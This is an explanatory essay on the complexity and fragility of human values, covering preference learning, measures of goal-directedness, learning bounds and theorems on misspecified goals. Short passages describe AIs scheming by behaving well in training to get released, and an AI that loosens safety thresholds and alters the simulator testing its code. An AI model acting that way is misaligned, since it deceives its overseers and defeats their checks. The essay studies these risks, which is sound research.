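Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions. These are about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and nobody can deduce them from behaviour. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how much developers would have to tell an AI. In the optimistic scenario, they label a few examples, for instance by marking a case of anchoring as a bias. The AI generalises from these labels well enough to understand what people mean by "preference" and "bias", and can then use everything people have written about psychology. Without the labels, it could treat these writings as mere behaviour, much as a listener might treat a dishonest politician's speech. In the pessimistic scenario, the brain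 uses the same machinery for biases and preferences, and the labels fail to separate them. Armstrong thinks anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a matter of taste. The AI would then make large errors wherever the developers hadn't supplied labels.

If D is the set of labelled examples and a fixed learning method can extract the true pair from D and the policies of everyone, including what they have written, then

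K(true pair | everyone's policies) ≤ K(D) + c.

Suppose that D takes 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. A simplicity prior could then make the true pair as little as 2^−10,000 times as probable as the degenerate ones, which would effectively rule it out. Yet developers could write the missing information on a single page. Conjecture 9 could therefore be true, and make the plan of relying on Occam's razor alone fail, even if an AI needs very little additional information. The difficulty would be working out what to write on that page and checking that the AI had generalised from it correctly.

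Evidence about what people approve of could also help. A commenter replying to Armstrong suggested comparing it with what people do, because many biases affect the two differently. The woman might eat from the open tin but approve when someone puts it away. Treating her approval as the better guide to what she wants is another normative assumption, though a modest one.

Developers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens could beat. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and has calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she wants to please Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. The reward functions for these two motives are negatives of each other in this hand, yet both lead her to call.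 If Alice's decision procedure takes the cards as input and calls when her chance of winning is above a half, she wants the money. If it takes Bob's manner as input and calls when her chance is below a half, she wants to please him. But an observer can only use this difference if they can tell which signals in her brain stand for the cards and which for Bob's manner.

### Measuring how well an agent achieves a goal

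Some researchers have proposed attributing goals to an agent based on how well they explain competent behaviour as well as how short they are. These proposals avoid the impossibility result by making normative assumptions about the agent, such as that it is fairly good at getting what it wants or that its mistakes are random.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device responds to each input according to a fixed rule, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal. In the general version, devices and goals both get a simplicity prior. The researchers then calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under all the devices together and under all the agents together. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then

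P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability that the agents give to the behaviour and D is the probability that the devices give to it.

A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when the temperature is too low" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the target". The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a Go program, is easier to describe as an agent because a list of its weights is much longer than a statement of the goal of winning at Go.

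They tested the idea in a grid of squares with four coloured balloons, where the only possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. Their devices reacted to the square ahead and the last move, so there were 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible fixed rules. The figures below are their results converted to bits, and a lower figure means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
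|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 93 | 133 with a fixed goal, 44 if the goal can change |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The system that went straight to a balloon was about a thousand times more likely to be an agent than a device. However, Orseau and colleagues had excluded most of the difficulties in advance. Each agent in their model has a fixed chance, anywhere from 0 to 1, of failing to choose the best action, and when it fails it picks at random among the others. Some agents therefore ignore or avoid their goal, but none makes systematic mistakes like the woman's with the biscuits. They also left "follow this exact path" off the list of four goals. If the model allowed systematic errors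 and an unlimited list of goals, the old ambiguity would return.

They also point out a limit that resembles the one in the proofs about planners and rewards. If running time is not penalized, a device can contain an interpreter that works out what an agent would do. Describing an agent as a device then never adds more than the length of that interpreter to the description. Penalizing devices for their computation removes this limit, but if agents' planning is still not penalized, everything may start to look like an agent. As one remedy, they suggest counting each bit of the goal twice.

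The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that applies to a much wider range of goals. In one version, the score of a utility function U is

score(U) = log(1/q) − K(U),

where q is the probability that a randomly drawn policy would achieve U at least as well as the agent does. The first term measures how impressive the agent's performance is if U is its goal, and the second is the penalty for a complicated goal.

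The result depends on how one draws the random policies. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions with four options each, and a 500-bit program can generate its actions. If every sequence of actions is equally likely, this one has probability 4^−1,000, or 2^−2,000, so the goal "take exactly these actions" scores 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 bits. Any regular behaviour would then look like skilled pursuit of that behaviour. Drawing policies from a simplicity prior solves this, because a 500-bit policy then has a probability of about 2^−500, and the goal's score falls to about zero.

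For example, suppose that a chess program's policy takes ten million bits, that "win" takes 100 bits given the rules, and that one random policy in 2^300 would win as often:

| Candidate goal | log(1/q) | K(U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Lose | about 0 | about 100 | about −100 |
| Follow this exact policy | about 10,000,000 | slightly more | just below 0 |
| No preference at all | 0 | a few bits | just below 0 |

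The measure correctly picks out winning and rejects the counterparts of the negated and degenerate pairs, but only if it penalises computation. Otherwise, a random program could match any chess player by searching every continuation. That program contains only the goal and a short search routine, so no goal could score more than the length of the routine. Adding the logarithm of the running time would give a full search of the roughly 10^120 possible games of chess a penalty of about 400 bits. Kosoy's broader definition penalises the use of several computing resources. It also penalises unusual beliefs, so that nobody can explain an action by supposing that the agent believed every alternative would be a disaster.

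The measure works less well for people who make systematic mistakes. In the biscuit example, suppose each of the four policies is equally likely. Three of them, including the woman's own, avoid biscuits at least as well as she does, so the goal of avoiding biscuits scores log(4/3), or about 0.4 bits. The goal of eating as many biscuits as possible scores the same. "Eat only when the tin is open" scores 2 bits, because only her own policy does that perfectly. Unless this goal takes about 1.6 bits more to state than the others, the measure will identify her weakness as her goal.

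A commenter on Kosoy's proposal raised a similar worry about happiness. People's behaviour might promote certain chemical states in the brain about as well as it promotes the kind of happiness they would endorse on reflection. If the chemical definition is shorter, the measure will favour it, even though an AI that adopted it might put everyone's brain in a vat. Kosoy accepts that the goals of imperfect agents are somewhat ambiguous, and hopes an AI could settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by avoiding risks. She also conjectured that if an agent is intelligent enough, all the goals that fit it well lead to nearly equivalent actions. She later said her formal statement of this was probably false, but a revised version might hold.

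Newer work reduces the ambiguity by restricting what goals can be about. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a goal predicts the system's actions. The measure can be applied to one utility function, a class of them, or every utility function that depends on a chosen set of variables. In the paper's opening example, a mouse goes left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right, and the candidate goals depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. This excludes "go left when the cheese is on the left" as a goal. A complexity penalty might not exclude it, because its description is so short. The choice of variables therefore acts partly as a normative assumption.

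*measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* suggests measuring an agent's intelligence before asking about its goals. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples both need energy and materials, so one could measure each agent's intelligence by how well it acquires such things, then look for the remaining differences between equally intelligent agents. According to the essay, these differences may not look like a utility function. For example, a mouse's brain might store learned estimates of how good each situation is, which mix the value of food with the value of a path that leads to food. Someone would then have to decide which of those values belong to the mouse's goal before measuring the length of the goal's description.

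## What length implies for learning a goal and for getting it slightly wrong

A long description does not by itself imply that a goal will be hard for a machine to learn, or that there is more room for an error that ruins the result. People often worry about both, and both worries have some basis.

### How many answers it takes

Arbital's running example is a specification of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, long. Suppose a machine has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions, and each of the 2^8,000 strings of that length is equally likely to be the right one. There are only 2^n possible sequences of n answers, so n answers can lead the machine to at most 2^n different specifications. To be sure of finding the right one, it needs at least 8,000 answers. With 7,950, its chance of being right is at most 2^−50, or about one in a million billion.

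One person could give eight thousand answers in only about 22 hours, at ten seconds each. If people answer wrongly one time in ten, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum number of answers rises to about 15,000. Even the 4.3 billion bits of the compressed genome would take 100,000 people only about five days, if each person answered every ten seconds around the clock and every answer provided a full bit.

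The answer to a real question rarely carries a full bit, because it does so only if the machine considered "yes" and "no" equally likely. Suppose one part of the specification is a rate of exchange between freedom and comfort, with 1,024 possible values. The machine can find the rate with ten well-chosen questions, since each can halve the remaining range. If it asked about randomly chosen trades, it would usually need more than a thousand questions, because it can't identify the exact rate until it has asked about the trades just above and just below it.

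Arbital describes a worse case, in which the labelled examples never reveal some of the bytes. If 50 of the 1,000 bytes make no difference to any example, 400 bits remain undetermined, and 2^400 specifications, or about 10^120, fit the data equally well. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help. To choose among these specifications, the machine would need answers to a different kind of question, or a prior that favors one of them.

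### What prior knowledge changes

The minimum of 8,000 answers applies to a machine that starts with no information about which specification is right. If it instead starts with a probability P(v) for each specification v, finding the right one takes about log(1/P(v)) ideal questions. A machine that spreads half of its probability evenly over a million specifications, including the right one, needs about 21 questions. A machine that gives the right specification a probability of only 2^−9,000 needs about 9,000, more than if it had started with no information.

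With a simplicity prior, description length limits the number of mistakes. Let y be what the machine already knows, and give each candidate v the weight 2^(−K(v|y)). The machine predicts each answer by a weighted vote, then discards every candidate that got it wrong. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The total starts at no more than 1, so after m mistakes at most 2^−m is left. If people always answer correctly, the right candidate is never discarded, so its weight can't exceed what is left, and

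number of mistakes ≤ K(v|y).

No machine can run this vote over all programs, because K isn't computable, but the same argument works for any fixed list of candidates with assigned code lengths. If a goal takes 100 bits to state to a machine that already has a lot of information about people, the machine will make at most 100 mistakes, whatever questions it is asked. The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen or how much harm each one does, so the hundredth could come after a million correct predictions and be the only one that does serious harm.

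A related result from learning theory says how much data is enough. A specification that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases has a chance of at most e^(−εn) of giving the right answer to n random questions. There are 2^k specifications of k bits, so if

n ≥ (k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every k-bit specification that fits all n answers is right in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases. For 8,000 bits, an error rate of 1 per cent and a 1-in-1,000 risk of failure, n is about 555,000. Doubling the length roughly doubles the number of answers. A long goal is therefore more expensive to learn than a short one, but the cost rises only in proportion to its length.

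This guarantee covers only cases drawn in the same way as the questions. Even among those, the machine may still be wrong about the remaining 1 per cent, which could include the cases that matter most.

### Does training favour short goals?

Training a neural network may also favor functions with short descriptions, even though it doesn't involve weighted voting. To see how this could happen, suppose a network's weights take N bits, and a function requires particular values for only k of them. Then 2^(N−k) settings of the weights compute that function. This is a fraction 2^−k of all settings, which matches the probability a simplicity prior assigns to a k-bit description. The bits in real networks don't divide so neatly into those that matter and those that don't, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 paper by Dingle and colleagues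 as evidence that machine-learning models generally tend to learn simple functions.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers how a bias towards simplicity could affect the goals of trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. That goal may differ from the one their developers had in mind. If several goals would produce equally good behaviour in training, the bias favours the one with the shortest description. A system might then learn a shorter goal instead of a long and complicated set of human values.

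There could be many such competitors. An AI that wanted only diamonds might behave well in training because it expected good behaviour to get it released, and many other goals would give an AI the same reason. In a 2023 report on AIs that might scheme in this way, Joe Carlsmith considered the argument that training would favour them because their goals can be simpler, but he suspected that the advantage was small. A capable AI needs concepts of diamonds, people and honesty to understand the world, whatever it wants, so its goal only has to point to concepts it already has.

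Rough arithmetic supports him. A pointer that picks one concept out of a trillion takes 40 bits. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 16 trillion bits, so a goal that needed no pointer would save less than three trillionths of the total.

But if training followed a simplicity prior exactly, a 40-bit difference in length would change the odds by a factor of about a trillion. How much a small difference matters therefore depends on how precisely training favours short descriptions. In Shaw and colleagues' experiment with small transformers, ordinary training ended far from the shortest description. If training large networks is similarly imprecise, 40 bits could easily matter less than which goal the network happened to form first.

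The bias also applies to the whole function a network computes, of which the goal is only a part, so a shorter goal doesn't guarantee a shorter description of the function. An AI that wants diamonds and behaves well for strategic reasons needs extra reasoning to get from its goal to good behavior, while an AI that wants to behave well can do so directly.

### The telephone number

The fragility thesis concerns an AI that has almost the right goal. LessWrong's older entry on the complexity of value compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a telephone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* credits the comparison to Yudkowsky. Arbital similarly suggests that an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes that specify worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the possible value instead of 95 per cent of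 it. The missing 50 bytes might be the ones that require a conscious being to experience the happy life.

Yudkowsky gave other examples in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. A mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time. A mind that valued the feelings of discovery and love, but not whether they corresponded to anything real, would feel that it had found the perfect lover without having found anyone. He added that not every such loss would destroy all value, but that more than one could. This is a weaker claim than the telephone comparison suggests, since dialing any digit wrong reaches the wrong person.

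The comparison also confuses a goal with the way it is written down. A shortest program, like a telephone number, has no redundancy, so changing one bit will usually produce something unrelated or nothing. But a designer could repeat every bit three times and have the reader go by the majority. The text would grow from 8,000 bits to 24,000 and remain readable after any single-bit change, while its Kolmogorov complexity would stay the same up to a constant. Any goal, simple or complex, has both fragile and sturdy descriptions, so the thesis is interesting only if it concerns errors in the goal itself.

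### Essentials and corner cases

Katja Grace questioned the thesis in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She pointed out that the usual examples involve leaving something out entirely, a mistake people make when writing a description by hand. Someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine that learned from pictures of faces is more likely to produce one that is slightly off. She also noted that the argument assumes an AI that takes over abruptly and keeps its values forever. If people can keep modifying AI systems, it matters whether they correct errors faster than the errors do damage.

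Her first point depends on how the machine uses what it has learned. A program that generates typical faces stays close to its examples, but one that searches all possible images for the highest-scoring one can end up far from them. Searches of this kind on image classifiers have found pictures that look like static to people.

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues that 99.9 per cent accuracy about human values would probably be good enough, because most of the information in any practical field concerns secondary matters and rare cases. Some mistakes are fatal, such as those of a doctor who has memorised 99.99 per cent of a textbook but believes that large doses of strychnine cure colds. But most faults in an aeroplane's seats, galley or lighting don't cause a crash. Every detail of human values would be equally vital only if there were a huge coincidence or very strong interactions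 between all the parts. Evolved systems tend to avoid such interactions, and living cells have many feedback loops that limit the effects of a disturbance.

The author also imagines humans finding the remains of an extinct alien species and trying to raise a new generation of its children, with access to the aliens' books and videos and a language model trained on their writing. The author puts the chance of a disastrous first attempt at under 10 per cent, and thinks it more likely than not that the humans would soon do better than abusive alien parents.

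Even so, a specification can consist almost entirely of corner cases and still be fragile. Suppose it has m essential parts and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that at least one essential part is wrong is

1 − (1 − e)^m.

At 99.9 per cent accuracy, e is 0.001, so the chance of getting at least one essential part wrong is about 1 per cent with ten essential parts, 10 per cent with a hundred and 63 per cent with a thousand. The number of other parts doesn't affect this chance, so a long specification with ten essential parts would be safer than a short one with a hundred.

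The author's optimism is reasonable if the essentials are few, or if the AI gets them right more often than the details. The second condition is plausible, because good textbooks put the essentials first. The author also assumes that the AI doesn't transform society using a model that is still partly wrong. This excludes the case that worries Yudkowsky most, in which an AI optimises a slightly wrong goal as hard as it can.

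### One wrong entry

Cross and colleagues study that case mathematically. In their simplest model, the world has a finite set X of possible states. A function f assigns each state a value to humans between 0 and 1, and training produces an AI with its own function, g. The researchers who train the AI can guarantee only that g differs from f in at most a fraction β of the states. The AI then pushes the world towards states where g is high. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if enough optimisation, whatever the method, drives the value to humans down to the minimum of f.

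They illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. The trains crash if both turn.

| Setting of the switches | Value to humans | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with the humans about three states out of four, but it prefers the fourth. According to Theorem 4.1, if f isn't constant and has no state with a value of 1, a catastrophic g exists exactly when β is at least 1/|X|. The proof constructs g by changing the worst state's value to 1 and leaving the other values unchanged. If β is smaller, g must equal f. A railway with 30 switches has more than a billion settings, so g could be catastrophic even if it were guaranteed to disagree with f on at most one setting in a billion.

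Theorem 4.2 covers the case where humans do consider some states perfect. If p states are perfect and f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic g exists exactly when β is at least (p + 1)/|X|. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, g would have to be wrong about at least 101 states to be catastrophic. Smaller errors can still lead to a bad outcome. An AI that wrongly rated only the worst state as perfect would be indifferent between that state and the 100 perfect ones, and might choose it. The definition doesn't count this as catastrophic, because some methods of optimisation would choose a perfect state.

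The construction behind Theorem 4.1 has a consequence for description length that Cross and colleagues don't derive. To turn f into g, a program needs only the number of the changed state and its new value. If a fixed-length number identifies the state, then

K(g|f) ≤ log|X| + (bits for the new value) + c,

where c also covers the instructions for reading that number. Apart from the constant, the state takes 2 bits for the four railway settings and about 30 for a billion. A program could even find the worst state by searching through f, so it wouldn't need the number, and K(g) would exceed K(f) by at most a constant. The wrong specification can therefore be within a few dozen bits of the right one, no matter how long the right one is. A small distance in bits doesn't limit the loss.

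A large distance in bits doesn't imply a large loss either. Shuffling the values of a million mediocre states could take millions of bits to describe, but it would make no difference to an AI that can reach the best state and still rates it highest.

The theorems show that catastrophic functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues extend the result to worlds that vary continuously, where adding a thin spike to f at its worst point gives a catastrophic g, however small the permitted disagreement. They acknowledge that this g isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

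Estimating the danger would require a probability for each g that training might produce. A simplicity prior is an obvious way to assign these probabilities, but, as they point out, the probability it gives to any one function depends on the reference machine. On a machine that can express "except the worst case" in very few bits, g would be almost as probable as f.

The number of options the AI compares also matters. Suppose one option in a million has a wildly inflated score. An AI that compares ten random options has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering one. An AI that compares a billion will encounter about a thousand and will probably choose one of them.

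### Omissions and wrong weights

Errors more ordinary than a spike can also do harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a goal that leaves out some of the things people care about. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only the first two, which are easier to measure.

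Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two at 6 each, for a total of 18, and none can fall below zero. At first the system can improve revenue and engagement while reducing the other two only slightly, and the total may rise as high as 20, with each at 5. But the system keeps increasing revenue and engagement until both are about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which leaves a total of about 14.1.

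Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, everything the goal omits ends up at its minimum. If anything omitted were above its minimum, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources for something the goal includes. The omission may shorten the goal's description only slightly, because once the four quantities are available, a program that adds all of them is barely longer than one that adds two.

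They also give a condition under which the losses can grow without limit. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this happens only if the omitted quantities can fall far enough. In his example, the true utility is happiness, x, plus beauty, y, where neither can be negative and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. Maximising happiness alone gives a total of about 4.25, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. The condition also excludes every utility function that sets a limit on how bad things can get.

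Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose a goal omits something that is currently above its minimum, and every achievable state in which that thing is at its minimum is worse than the present. Then maximising the incomplete goal will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers might gain by accepting slightly less significant work, but no number of papers would make up for work of no significance. The condition is plausible for things like freedom or consciousness, and it doesn't depend on how many bits they take to specify. Neth notes that the result applies only in the long run, so it doesn't establish how soon the decline begins.

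A goal can also include everything people care about but give those things the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights, it might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Setting a single weight to one part in a thousand takes only ten bits, but getting those bits wrong could account for most of the difference between a good restaurant and a terrible one. The damage is limited, though, because an AI like this will end up somewhere on the frontier where one quantity can't rise unless another falls. The loss therefore depends on how bad the worst point on that frontier is.

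*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of a reward function that mistakenly rewards an intermediate state as well as the goal. The agent gets a reward of M for reaching the goal and M/20 for each time step it spends in the state just before it. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If it can be at the goal only one time step in a hundred, going there earns an average of about M/100 per time step, while staying in the intermediate state earns M/20. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state and never reaches the goal.

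### How much information would be enough?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information designers would have to give a very capable AI to avoid catastrophe. They compare an untrained robot, which acts at random and falls over, useless but harmless, with a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal, which could rearrange the whole world. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two results.

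In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either good or bad, and only some outcomes will turn out to be achievable. The designers don't know in advance which ones. Under the model's assumptions, the information about the true goal that the AI's goal must contain is at least

(1/p) · d bits,

where p is the probability that a given outcome is achievable and d is the information needed to make a good outcome sufficiently likely. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is good and the designers want a 90 per cent chance of a good one. Then

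d = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits.

If p is one in a million, the designers have to send about 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte. The factor of a million arises because most of the outcomes they recommend will be impossible, so they need a long list of alternatives.

This lower bound doesn't conflict with Chaitin's theorem, because it is an average over many possible goals. It also can't show that human values are complex, because the proof in effect assumes that values have no pattern to exploit. It treats the value of each outcome as independent of all the others, as if each were set by tossing a biased coin.

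Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same value. They argue that the list of alternatives would still be very long, because similar outcomes are likely to be achievable or impossible together. Their argument seems doubtful for broad groups. If the AI could almost always reach some outcome in a given group, p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to about 8.5 bits.

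They suggest that, for an AI that maintains software, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. But their formula counts only the bits needed to distinguish safe outcomes from the rest, which could be far fewer than the bits in a complete description. They also point out that the designers could send less information at the start if the AI kept asking questions and learning from feedback.

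Their last theorem gives a reason to limit how hard an AI pursues its goal. Under a mild condition, some imperfect goal improves on the starting point if the AI pursues it gently enough, however few bits the designers can send. For example, an AI with the goal of reducing power cuts might begin by repairing faults. If it pushed further, it might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that tests its code.

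A quantiliser, an AI design that Cross and colleagues also recommend considering, can limit the pressure. It chooses at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of options instead of taking the best-scoring one. If one option in a million has a falsely high score, such options make up at most one in 10,000 of the top 1 per cent, so the AI will rarely choose one. But it will usually miss the best option even when the scores are right.
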